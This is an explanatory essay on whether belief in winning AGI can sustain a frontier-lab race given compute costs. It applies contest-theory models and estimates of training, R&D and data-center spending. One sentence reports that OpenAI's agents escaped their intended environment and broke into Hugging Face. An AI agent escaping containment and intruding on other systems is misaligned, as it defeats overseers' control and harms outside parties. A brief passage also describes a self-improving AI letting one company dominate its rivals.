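# Can belief in winning AGI sustain a race when compute costs tens of billions?

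## The motive to race and the means to race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to the September 2026 Axios article *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A handful of companies are trying to build AGI, and several of their leaders think it matters a great deal who builds it first. The chips, buildings and electricity needed for the attempt cost tens of billions of dollars.

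A company may be convinced that the first AGI will be worth trillions and still be unable to pay for its next data center. It might then find the money elsewhere, get more out of the chips it already has, or slow down. Whether its conviction still produces a race may vary by company and depends on how one defines a race.

### Compute, training and inference

A frontier lab is a company developing AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the standard examples, and Meta is spending heavily to join them. Frontier labs' main physical input is compute, the computing capacity used to build and run AI systems, which can be measured in chips, chip-hours, operations or dollars.

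A current AI model is a very large network of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Later stages refine the result, for example by rewarding the model for correct answers to mathematics problems. Inference is running the trained model, whether for a paying customer or a researcher inside the lab. Training and inference both need chips, so a lab with a fixed stock of them has to choose between serving customers and building the next model.

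More compute has made models better by allowing bigger networks, which can hold more patterns, and more training data, which gives them more patterns to find. Both increase the number of calculations in a training run. Bengio and colleagues attribute most of the past decade's gains to larger training runs. More recently, they write, a growing part has come from refinement after the first stage of training and from letting a model work through intermediate steps before it answers, which uses extra compute at inference. Compute still matters, but it now improves models in several ways, so a lab that is short of money has some choice about which to cut.

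### Why some people expect a single winner

The winner-take-all belief is that the first developer of AGI will capture most of its value. This is far from obvious, because rivals copied and improved on most earlier technologies, and early leads shrank. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) compares the expectation that a lead in AGI will shrink in the same way with the expectation that an early lead will help the developer extend it.

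The study describes several ways this could happen. Better AI could speed up AI research, so that the leader improves faster than anyone behind it. Wide use of a system could generate experience that makes the system better, which attracts more users. Income from deployment could also pay for more hardware than a follower can afford. Only the first requires AI that improves AI. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions and found two stable patterns. In one, imitation and the slow build-up of capital closed the gap between the rivals. In the other, the feedback passed a threshold and even a modest lead grew into dominance. However, the rivals in the model are two economies, and its AGI works reliably and can replace human labor perfectly. The results support the winner-take-all belief as a possibility, but they do not show that one company would win.

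In one of these loops, the leader keeps its lead by reinvesting its earnings in hardware. If a lead lasts this way, capital helps determine both who finishes first and how much finishing first is worth.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described an extreme version of the single-winner outcome to employees in October 2026. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported the meeting. In The News International's retelling, *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), one developer achieves AI that can improve itself, gains overwhelming economic power and deprives its rivals of hardware. Altman reportedly called this outcome terrible and preferred international oversight, and in the same meeting told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors.

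Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in September 2025 that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Fortune, 2025). He worried that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans, might be possible in three years while Meta had built for five. This fear of being late is compatible with there being several winners, but it motivates spending in much the same way as a belief that only one company can win.

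A lab can want to build AGI first for the rewards, but also because it doesn't want anyone else to have them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors continued, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay the month before that the prize is too glittering for anyone inside the race to be trusted to slow it down, according to Quartz's paraphrase.

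### When money is the limit that counts

A lab's motive is what it thinks winning is worth and how likely it thinks winning is. Its means are the money and compute it can command. A small calculation shows how strong the motive can get. Say that a lab values first place at $1 trillion more than second place, and thinks one more data center would raise its chance of winning by five percentage points. To that lab the data center is worth

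0.05 × $1 trillion = $50 billion,

before it has earned anything from customers. The numbers are only illustrative, but with a large enough prize almost any price will look reasonable to a believer. The calculation does not produce the $50 billion, of course. Somebody has to hand it over, and a lender who can get back at most the loan plus interest has no share in the trillion.

Lack of money changes what the lab does only if money is a binding constraint, meaning that having slightly more of it would lead the lab to do more. Suppose a baker has one oven, which is full all morning, and three spare sacks of flour. A second oven would allow the baker to make more bread, but a fourth sack would not, so only the oven is a binding constraint. If the baker has enough savings for a second oven but the manufacturer has a six-month waiting list, money is not a binding constraint either, because extra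 cash would not increase the amount of bread baked that morning.

Frontier labs have to wait for chips, power connections and other inputs, so an extra billion dollars speeds a lab up only if the lab can soon turn it into working compute. The constraint that limits labs most can also change from year to year. In *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*, Ma (2026) described capital as the newest shortage, on top of existing shortages of chips and materials. A constraint can also slow a lab without stopping it. A lab that can afford only 100,000 of the 120,000 chips it would have bought is still in the race.

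### Pace, effort share and the gap

"Racing intensity" runs together at least three quantities, and money may limit one and leave the others alone.

Pace is how fast the most capable systems improve. Effort share is the fraction of a lab's resources that goes into moving faster rather than into safety work or serving customers. The gap is how far the leader is ahead of its followers, measured in months or test scores.

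If a lab that devotes 80 percent of its resources to moving faster loses half its budget and keeps that share the same, it will probably make slower progress, but its priorities will not have changed. A funding shortage could therefore slow AI down without making labs more careful.

Economic theory gives some support to separating the motive to race from the means. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always makes the expected arrival of AGI earlier. The number of firms has a separate effect, because splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts a larger share of it toward speed.

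A shortage of money could widen or narrow the gap between the leading lab and the others. If it mainly affects the weaker labs, the leader pulls ahead. But the leader may have the most to lose if it relied on the largest compute purchases.

### Three positions

One view is that a lack of money would end the race. *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) states the financial part of this view in its title. Ma reports that Hock Tan, chief executive of the chip company Broadcom, has warned that capital could become the biggest constraint on AI, and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia has said capital is scarce for neoclouds, the smaller companies that rent out AI chips and usually borrow to buy them. Tan and Huang sell chips, so they have some interest in blaming any disappointment on the supply of money rather than on demand for their products. They are also talking about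 construction, and the argument that a funding shortage would end the race needs a further step. Roughly, labs that spend more than they earn depend on outside investors, who ask for profits when money gets tight, so the labs move people and chips from research to products that sell. This argument is weaker for companies that can fund frontier research with large profits from other businesses, Google being the clearest case. A funding shortage might leave such companies still racing, with fewer competitors.

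Others expect labs that believe in AGI to find the money, or to spread the spending over a longer period. Zuckerberg's remark is the plainest statement of the willingness to overspend, but he added that Meta was "not at risk of going out of business," as Windows Central reported. A lab without a profitable parent lacks that security. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, says that lenders have become cautious but the data centers will still get built, "just slower." Governments could also step in. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause," as quoted by Axios. Bessent was arguing against a slowdown and promised nobody any money, but a government that thinks this way has a reason to step in if private investors pull back. The difficulty is that investors and taxpayers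 need not share a lab's estimate of the prize.

The remaining position is that efficiency and cheap research keep the race fast on smaller budgets. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of capability. If a new method needs half as much compute, half the budget achieves the same result. Bengio and colleagues supply the best material for this view, though they do not argue that money has stopped mattering. They describe distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and note that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. They add that methods for spreading training over many sites have made many projects less dependent on large central facilities, which helps developers with fewer resources. But they also note that distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it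 cannot directly advance the frontier. Cheap imitation keeps followers close to the leaders, but a fast race on small budgets would also require cheap ways to make new discoveries.

The three positions lead to different expectations about what would happen if money stayed scarce for a year or more while the labs' beliefs about AGI did not change.

| Position | Pace | Effort share | Gap between leader and followers |
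|---|---|---|---|
| Money is the gate | Drops sharply, as labs cancel large purchases and training runs | Falls, as labs turn to products that earn money | Widens, with labs that lack profits of their own dropping out |
| Belief finds or stretches the money | Dips for a while; labs delay projects but seldom cancel them | Holds or rises, as labs protect research and cut other things | Changes little among labs that can find new backers |
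| Efficiency keeps the race fast | Falls by much less than spending does | Holds, with more of the effort going into better methods | Narrows, and some low-budget labs reach the frontier themselves |

These views can be true of different labs at the same time. Money may limit a startup that lives from one funding round to the next, while a company with a large advertising business keeps buying compute. The money view and the efficiency view differ most on whether a lab that loses half its compute loses about half its progress or a tenth. A useful test of the belief view is whether labs shrink their plans or look for other investors when borrowing gets harder.

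A slower pace would not by itself prove the money view right, because labs now have other reasons to slow down. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Amodei proposed limits of this kind on condition that the whole industry coordinated, Umoh reported in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*. OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A coordinated slowdown would also ease the labs' finances, which invites suspicion about their motives. However, Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*,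 found that public evidence does not establish cost as the reason for the appeals. The most useful cases for deciding between the three positions are therefore those in which a lab's access to money changed while its view of the prize and the danger stayed much the same.

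## How a spending limit works in a contest for a very large prize

In economics, a contest is a competition in which participants spend money or effort to win something and the losers do not get their spending back. Lobbying, lawsuits and patent races are the usual examples, and a race to AGI is similar enough to analyze with the same mathematics.

In the simplest contest model, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced, a participant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A lab that spends $50 billion of the $150 billion total has a one-in-three chance.

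### The raffle without a limit

Suppose that N labs each value first place at V and get nothing for losing. If a lab spends x and its rivals together spend Y, its expected gain is

V × x/(x + Y) − x.

The first dollars buy a lot of probability. Later ones buy less, because more and more of the other tickets in the drum are the lab's own. The lab should keep spending until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar. That extra dollar is worth

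V × Y/(x + Y)²,

so the lab stops where this expression equals 1. If all the labs reason in the same way they all spend the same amount, which makes Y equal to (N − 1)x, and the condition becomes

x = V(N − 1)/N².

At this level, no lab could do better by changing only its own spending, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium. Corchón proves in *The theory of contests* that this equilibrium is the only one, and the proof covers a wider family of contests.

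With three labs and a prize of $1 trillion, each lab would spend two ninths of it, about $222 billion, for a total of about $667 billion. With more labs, each would spend less, but the total would rise. Ten labs would spend $90 billion each, or $900 billion together.

### Adding a budget

A spending limit gives every lab a budget B that it cannot exceed. If B is larger than V(N − 1)/N², the labs never reach it and their spending doesn't change. If B is smaller, every lab spends all of it.

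If three labs have $50 billion each, the budget limits spending when two ninths of V is more than $50 billion, or when V is above $225 billion. Above that threshold, stronger belief has no effect on spending. A lab that values first place at $300 billion spends $50 billion, and so does a lab that values it at $30 trillion.

A lab's belief about the value of the prize still affects how much it would pay for a bigger budget. When all three labs spend $50 billion, spending one more dollar is worth exactly a dollar to a lab that values the prize at $225 billion, $4.44 to one that values it at $1 trillion, and about $44 to one that values it at $10 trillion. The $225 billion threshold is exact only if both rivals spend their whole budgets, but it is not very sensitive to how much they spend. A lab that values the prize at $225 billion holds money back only if its rivals together spend less than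 $25 billion, and it then already has about a two-thirds chance of winning.

People in experiments don't always bid as the theory predicts. Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019), in *The effects of conflict budget on the intensity of conflict*, ran raffle contests with low, medium and high budgets, chosen so that the predicted bid was the same in all three. Bids rose between the low and medium budgets, then fell between medium and high. The researchers suggest that they fell because winning matters less to people who already have a lot. A budget may thus affect behavior even when, in theory, it isn't binding.

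### Cutting everyone's budget, or only one

Suppose the three labs have $60 billion each and value the prize at $1 trillion. They spend everything, and each has a one-third chance of winning. If a funding shortage halves all three budgets, total spending drops from $180 billion to $90 billion, but each lab still has a one-third chance. If the shortage halves only one lab's budget, that lab spends $30 billion of the $150 billion total and has a 20 percent chance, while its rivals have 40 percent each.

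If only one lab has to cut its spending by $30 billion, its chance of winning falls by 13 percentage points. At the lab's own valuation of the prize, that loss is worth about $133 billion, more than four times the $30 billion it saves. If every lab makes the same cut, each saves $30 billion and its chance of winning stays the same. Labs in this position would resist a limit that applied only to them but welcome one that applied to every lab.

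A shared limit also lowers spending without lowering the effort share, the fraction of its budget that a lab puts into the race. The labs spend 100 percent of their budgets on the race both before and after the cut. A lab with $300 billion would have spent only $222 billion, or 74 percent, so tightening a loose budget can raise the share. However, labs in the raffle have nothing else worth buying, whereas other models let them divide resources between speed and safety.

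Some evidence from the drug industry suggests that relative budgets matter. *Cash breeds success* uses data on pharmaceutical patents awarded in the United States between 1975 and 1999 to study races between an established firm and an entrant. The established firm had better prospects when it had fewer cash constraints and when the entrant had more. Drug development differs from AI in many ways, and the study does not test what happens when all the competitors are short of cash at once.

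The result for shared cuts assumes that each lab's chance of winning depends on the ratio of the labs' spending. In some of the alternatives that Corchón reviews, it depends on the difference instead. Suppose two labs have $60 billion and $30 billion, and each billion dollars of lead adds one percentage point to an even chance. The richer lab then has an 80 percent chance of winning. Halving both budgets reduces its lead to $15 billion and its chance to 65 percent, so the shared cut helps the poorer lab. Corchón finds such rules problematic because the answer changes with the unit of measurement, but they show that a proportional cut is neutral only under particular assumptions.

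### When the highest spender wins for certain

In an all-pay auction, everyone pays what they bid and the highest bidder always wins, unlike in a raffle, where the biggest spender can still lose. Che and Gale (1998) used this kind of contest in *Caps on Political Lobbying* and found that a limit on campaign contributions can increase the money in politics.

Suppose lab A values the prize at 100 and lab B at 60, in units that could be billions of dollars. B will never spend more than 60, so A could win for certain by spending slightly more than that. But if B expects this, it will spend nothing, and then A could win with a bid of 1, which B could beat with a bid of 2. No pair of fixed bids is stable. In equilibrium, each lab chooses its bid at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its strategy. A is equally likely to bid any amount between 0 and 60, so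 it spends 30 on average. B stays out 40 percent of the time and otherwise bids like A, so it spends 18 on average. The expected total is 48, and A wins 70 percent of the time.

If each lab's spending is capped at 29, A can no longer deter B with the prospect of a higher bid. If both labs bid 29, a coin toss decides the winner. A 50 percent chance at a prize it values at 60 is worth 30 to B, slightly more than the 29 it pays, and the same chance is worth 50 to A. Both labs therefore bid 29 every time. Total spending is now 58, and A's chance of winning has fallen to 50 percent.

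A cap raises the expected total only if it is between 24 and 30. Below 30, which is half of B's valuation, both labs bid the full cap, so the total is twice the cap and exceeds 48 only if the cap is above 24. Caps between 30 and 60 leave the expected total at 48, and caps below 24 reduce it. Che and Gale suggest that limits on research spending could likewise raise the total and bring the innovation sooner.

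A cap can also bring in new contestants. Without one, only the two labs with the highest valuations spend. If a third lab, C, values the prize at 57 and the cap is 18, a one-in-three chance of winning is worth 19 to C. All three labs can then profitably bid 18, for a total of 54. Something similar seems to have happened in American politics. *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* finds that state laws limiting contributions increased the number of political action committees, the organizations that collect and hand out campaign money, although very strict limits reduced it.

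Che and Gale's result depends on two assumptions that matter for AI. The first is that the highest spender always wins, with no role for luck. Fang (2002) proves in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* that a cap does not raise total spending in the raffle, where luck helps decide the winner. With the same valuations of 100 and 60, A spends 23.4 in an uncapped raffle and B spends 14.1, for a total of 37.5. A cap of 20 lowers A's spending to 20 and leads B to raise its own to 14.6, but the total still falls to 34.6.

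The other is the coin toss. Szech (2015), in *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, lets ties go to one side more often than the other, and finds that the increase in spending turns into a decrease if the stronger contestant wins all ties. B then knows that it will lose whenever A bids the cap, and it mostly stays out. Her formulas give these results for the example:

| Rule | A's average spending | B's average spending | Total | A's chance |
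|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 30 | 18 | 48 | 70% |
| Cap of 29, coin toss | 29 | 29 | 58 | 50% |
| Cap of 29, A wins ties | 22 | 4 | 26 | 93% |

In *Politician Preferences, Law-Abiding Lobbyists and Caps on Political Lobbying*, Pastine and Pastine (2008) model a politician who already leans toward one side. They find that tightening a binding cap always reduces expected contributions.

Two labs that spend the same amount on AI research are unlikely to be equally advanced, since one will have better methods or a head start, and research involves a lot of luck. Che and Gale's finding that a spending limit can raise total spending is therefore a poor forecast for AI. The mechanism may still matter, because a lab that can outspend everyone may discourage weaker rivals, who may try harder if a limit stops it from doing so.

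### Unequal and secret budgets

A legal cap is the same for everyone, but limits caused by a shortage of money usually differ between contestants. Pastine and Pastine (2022), in *Equilibrium existence and expected payoffs in all-pay auctions with constraints*, let each contestant have its own limit. Their analysis depends on each contestant's reach, the highest bid it is both willing and able to make.

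Suppose that in the all-pay auction A still values the prize at 100 but has to spend less than 40, while B values it at 60 and has no limit. A's reach is now 40 and B's is 60. B can guarantee a win by spending 40, which leaves it a gain of 20. In equilibrium, A's chance of winning is only 13 percent, down from 70 percent in the original example, even though A wants the prize much more than B does.

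Labs also seldom know exactly how much money a rival can raise. *On the Continuous Equilibria of Affiliated-Value, All-Pay Auctions with Private Budget Constraints* (Kotowski and Li, 2014) studies an all-pay auction in which each bidder knows its own budget and has its own estimate of the prize, but cannot see anyone else's. It finds that budget limits make some well-funded bidders with middling valuations bid more. With these limits, a slightly higher bid beats rivals who value the prize more but have run out of money, as well as rivals whose estimates are slightly higher than those of the rivals already beaten. The extra spending is worthwhile because it raises the chance of winning by more than it would without budget limits.

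In one of Kotowski and Li's examples, two bidders each receive a signal between 0 and 1, and the prize is worth the average of the two signals. Budgets range from 0.08 to 0.75. A bidder with a signal of 0.6 would bid 0.18 if there were no budget limits. Solving the paper's equation with the limits in place gives a bid of about 0.24, if the bidder can afford it. A bidder with a signal of 1 bids 0.479 instead of 0.5. The same mechanism makes the effect of larger budgets hard to predict, because when budgets generally increase, some bidders raise their bids and others lower them.

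A company with large profits from other businesses and only moderate faith in AGI closely resembles the well-funded bidder in the middle. News that its rivals are running short of cash could make it spend more. This again depends on the biggest spender being certain to win, since Kotowski and Li don't analyze raffle-style contests.

### Where AI labs depart from the model

Nobody knows what AGI will be worth, so the assumption of a known prize is false, but the result does not depend much on it. Labs may well also overestimate their own chances of building AGI first. In the standard raffle, the participants together never spend more than the prize, but *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) shows that they can if there are enough of them and they are sufficiently overconfident. A binding budget largely removes this problem. Once every lab is past the $225 billion threshold, a lab that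 overestimates the prize tenfold spends the same as one that values it correctly.

Assuming fixed budgets is a more serious failing. A lab's belief that it can win can increase its budget if investors share that belief. Funding limits are also seldom absolute. A lab can often get another billion by paying more interest or giving up more of the company, so funding tends to become more expensive as the lab asks for more.

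In the raffle, suppose that every dollar a lab spends really costs it two, because of what it has to promise investors. Corchón's more general formula divides spending by this cost, so three labs competing for $1 trillion would spend $111 billion each instead of $222 billion. If they came to value the prize at $2 trillion, they would each spend $222 billion again. Stronger belief can therefore raise a lab's spending when funding is expensive, but not when the lab has already reached a fixed spending limit.

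The difference also affects the all-pay auction. Kaplan and Wettstein (2005), in a comment on *Caps on Political Lobbying*, let contestants exceed the cap at a cost, such as the risk of punishment, and found that such a cap reduces spending. Che and Gale (2006), in a reply also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, argued that such a cap can still increase spending if it narrows the gap between the contestants, as it might when one raises funds more easily than the other. Their earlier article, *Rent Dissipation When Rent Seekers Are Budget Constrained* (1997), pointed out that when contestants have to borrow, their spending may understate what the contest costs them.

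Labs also choose their financing with their rivals in mind. Banerji and Fang's *Money as a weapon* models a startup that has opened a new market which a cash-rich company might enter. The startup's choice of funding can help keep that company out, but it can also make competition fiercer if the company enters anyway. Because the startup chooses its budget as part of the competition, the budget can't be treated as a fixed limit on its other choices.

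The assumption that losers get nothing is probably also wrong. Several labs already sell their models, and a lab that comes second to AGI might still have a valuable business. If every loser receives some amount W, the labs compete only for the difference between V and W. Suppose first place is worth $1 trillion and losing is worth $800 billion. Each of three labs then competes for the $200 billion difference and wants to spend only $44 billion, so a $50 billion budget no longer constrains them. A lab can therefore expect AGI to be extremely valuable and still have limited reason to outspend its rivals. This holds only if losers are guaranteed W regardless of what they spend. Corchón notes that a contestant's chance of winning can also be interpreted as its share of the prize. If labs divide the AGI market in proportion to their spending, they spend just as much as they would if one winner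 took the whole prize.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that even a large danger from AGI, if labs share it, need not make them hold back. If a catastrophe would hurt both racers equally whoever caused it, it lowers the value of going first and the value of waiting by the same amount, so it does not affect the choice between them. It does not affect spending in the raffle either, as long as the probability of a catastrophe does not depend on how much a lab spends. If spending more makes a catastrophe likelier, the danger does give a lab a reason to hold back, but on a tight budget the last dollar brings in much more than a dollar of expected winnings. A lab with $50 billion that values the prize at $1 trillion gets $4.44 of expected winnings from its last dollar. It would hold that dollar back only if spending it added more than $3.44 to the lab's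 own expected loss from a catastrophe.

Tan contrasts this result with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players can settle into mutual restraint if the expected harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Players in that model choose whether to race, whereas Tan assumes the race has already begun. Frontier labs are closer to Tan's case, though they can still negotiate. Tan finds that sharing the prize, or making developers liable for the harm they cause, would weaken the incentive to rush.

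The raffle's last simplification is that money turns smoothly into progress. If returns diminish, so that a lab's number of tickets grows with the square root of its spending, the lab whose budget alone is cut from $60 billion to $30 billion has a 26 percent chance of winning instead of 20 percent. Labs also want to spend half as much for a prize of any given value, so a $50 billion budget limits their spending only if the prize is worth more than $450 billion.

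Minimum sizes are a more serious problem for the model, because a shared cut leaves the contest unchanged only if every lab can still afford to compete. A data center can't train anything without a power connection, and half the chips needed for a training run may not produce a model half as good. Suppose that a lab needs at least $40 billion to compete at the frontier. If only one of the three labs drops from $60 billion to $30 billion, it can no longer compete, and the other two each have a 50% chance of winning. If all three drop to $30 billion, none of them can compete.

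## What a place at the frontier costs

In the raffle, a shared cut stopped being neutral once each lab needed at least $40 billion to compete, a figure that was made up. The real minimum depends on what one counts, and people often mix up three AI costs: the chips for one training run, a year of research, and the data centers used both for research and to serve customers. The largest is more than a hundred times the smallest.

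### One training run

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research organization Epoch AI, price a training run by counting chip-hours. A run needs a certain number of operations, mostly multiplications and additions. Divide that number by what one chip gets through in an hour, multiply by the hourly rent, and the result is the cost:

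cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Chip speed is in operations per second, and the 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, which is usually far below 100 percent because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Nvidia's H100 and H800 chips have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 25 percent utilization, one chip performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 112 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $225 million. About 52,000 chips would finish it in three months.

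Denain and Wu put utilization between 15 and 35 percent for the first stage of training, and rent between $1.50 and $3 per chip-hour. Across those ranges, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs from $120 million to $560 million. Reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards the model for good answers, costs more per operation because the model first has to write the answers, which uses less of the chips' capacity. At 5 percent utilization, 10²⁶ operations cost $1.1 billion. A run can therefore become more expensive without using more operations, if more of them go into the later stage.

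A lab that owns its chips pays no rent, but its chips lose value as better ones appear. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) calculated the hardware cost of a training run as the value the hardware lost during the run. They assumed that hardware loses about 28 percent of its value in a year, so a three-month run uses up about 8 percent. On this basis, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train, including energy. Buying the hardware cost an estimated $800 million. A company that wanted to train one model and then close would have needed much closer to $800 million than $40 million, unless it could rent or resell the hardware.

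Cottier and colleagues also calculated a trend from 41 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The cost of a run had risen by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If costs kept rising at that rate from GPT-4's $40 million, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. It would cost about $0.6 billion at the low end of the interval and $2.3 billion at the high end.

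Cottier and colleagues' data stop in 2023, but a later estimate fits their trend fairly well. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs for all its released models, including GPT-4.5 but excluding the experiments leading up to them. The trend gives roughly $190 million for the largest run at the end of 2024, or about $390 million at rental prices, which Cottier and colleagues found to be about twice as high on average as their own estimates. Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected more, saying in 2024 that a single run would cost close to $1 billion that year and up to $10 billion within the following two years.

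Developers of closed models have disclosed little about their training compute since early 2025, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes. Estimates for the largest training runs of 2026 therefore have to start from company-wide spending.

### Where the rest of the research compute goes

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was renting data centers with the computing power of about 1.7 million H100 chips, by Epoch AI's estimate. At 25 percent utilization, that many chips could complete the $225 million run in less than three days. Nobody could spread a single run so efficiently over so many sites, but judging by this calculation, OpenAI probably uses most of its chips for something else.

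A lab uses some of its compute to serve customers and some to develop models, which is called R&D compute. R&D compute covers experiments at various scales, models that the lab never releases, and synthetic data (training examples written by other models), as well as final training runs.

Denain and Wu estimated how much of this total goes into final runs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the number of operations used to train each company's released models and converted it to dollars with the formula above. Because a lab pays for a model's development before releasing it, they compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later. They then compared the results with Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI.

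| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | about $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |

These estimates are very uncertain. Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times, drawing utilization, rent and any undisclosed operation counts at random from plausible ranges. One MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5. This understates the true share, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves its experiments in the total. The study also gives two ranges for utilization in reinforcement learning, 5 to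 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. The lower range would make the final runs more expensive.

None of this changes the main finding, since final runs would have to cost several times more than estimated to make up most of the spending at OpenAI or Z.ai. That finding is about money, however. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting.

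Earlier estimates of model development costs look too low. For the models they studied most closely, Cottier and colleagues assumed that total development took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final training run. The shares in the table imply 4.4 times at MiniMax, 8 times at Z.ai and more than 10 times at OpenAI.

Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to show whether being at the frontier lowers a lab's share. It might, because a frontier lab has to find out for itself which ideas work, while followers can learn from its results. MiniMax fits this explanation, but Z.ai doesn't.

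### What whole companies spend

Anthropic's spending is the best documented, because the company filed a prospectus in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

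OpenAI started out spending much more than Anthropic, but Anthropic has closed much of the gap. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute, and Anthropic spent just over 40 percent of that. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter.

Compute makes up more than half of Anthropic's operating expenses. Those expenses totaled $17.5 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Staff are another large expense at frontier labs. Cottier and colleagues found that researchers and engineers, including their equity, accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the development cost of four earlier models. Energy accounted for only 2 to 6 percent, though a lab may wait years for a power connection.

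Research took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to R&D and $2.7 billion to inference, by Epoch AI's breakdown. In the first half of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that less than a third of that went to serving customers. If research also took 60 to 70 percent of the third-quarter bill, Anthropic was spending on R&D compute at an annual rate of $24 billion to $28 billion.

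If final runs took between 10 and 23 percent of R&D compute, as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, Anthropic would be spending roughly $2 billion to $6 billion a year on final runs for all its released models combined. A single $1 billion run is plausible on those numbers, and the old trend may still be about right. A $10 billion run would be plausible at Anthropic only if final runs now take a much larger share of R&D compute.

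Companies usually measure data centers in gigawatts, because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. According to Epoch AI, a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, and servers make up 60 percent of the total cost of ownership. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has estimated the cost at as much as $50 billion per gigawatt, according to a sponsored article in The Information.

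OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 the year before that. Outside forecasters expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to have five or six gigawatts by the end of 2026. At $38 billion per gigawatt, six gigawatts would cost $228 billion to build. Neither lab has to pay that much at once, because both mainly rent their compute.

Under a deal from April 2026, for example, Anthropic will pay Amazon more than $100 billion over a decade for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity to train and run its Claude models, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Building five gigawatts at the typical price would cost $190 billion up front. The two sums aren't strictly comparable, since Amazon can use chips of its own design and may deliver less than the maximum. Still, renting replaces a large initial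 purchase with annual payments.

### Which bill keeps competitors out

| Bill | Approximate size | Does a frontier lab have to pay it? |
|---|---|---|
| One final training run | $225 million for 10²⁶ operations; perhaps $1 billion or more for the largest in 2026 | Yes, for each new model trained from the beginning |
| A year of R&D compute | $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024; an estimated $24 billion to $28 billion at Anthropic's late-2026 rate | Yes, every year, though the minimum may be lower |
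| Data centers for research and customers | $38 billion per gigawatt up front; about $190 billion to $228 billion for five or six gigawatts | No, if it can rent them |

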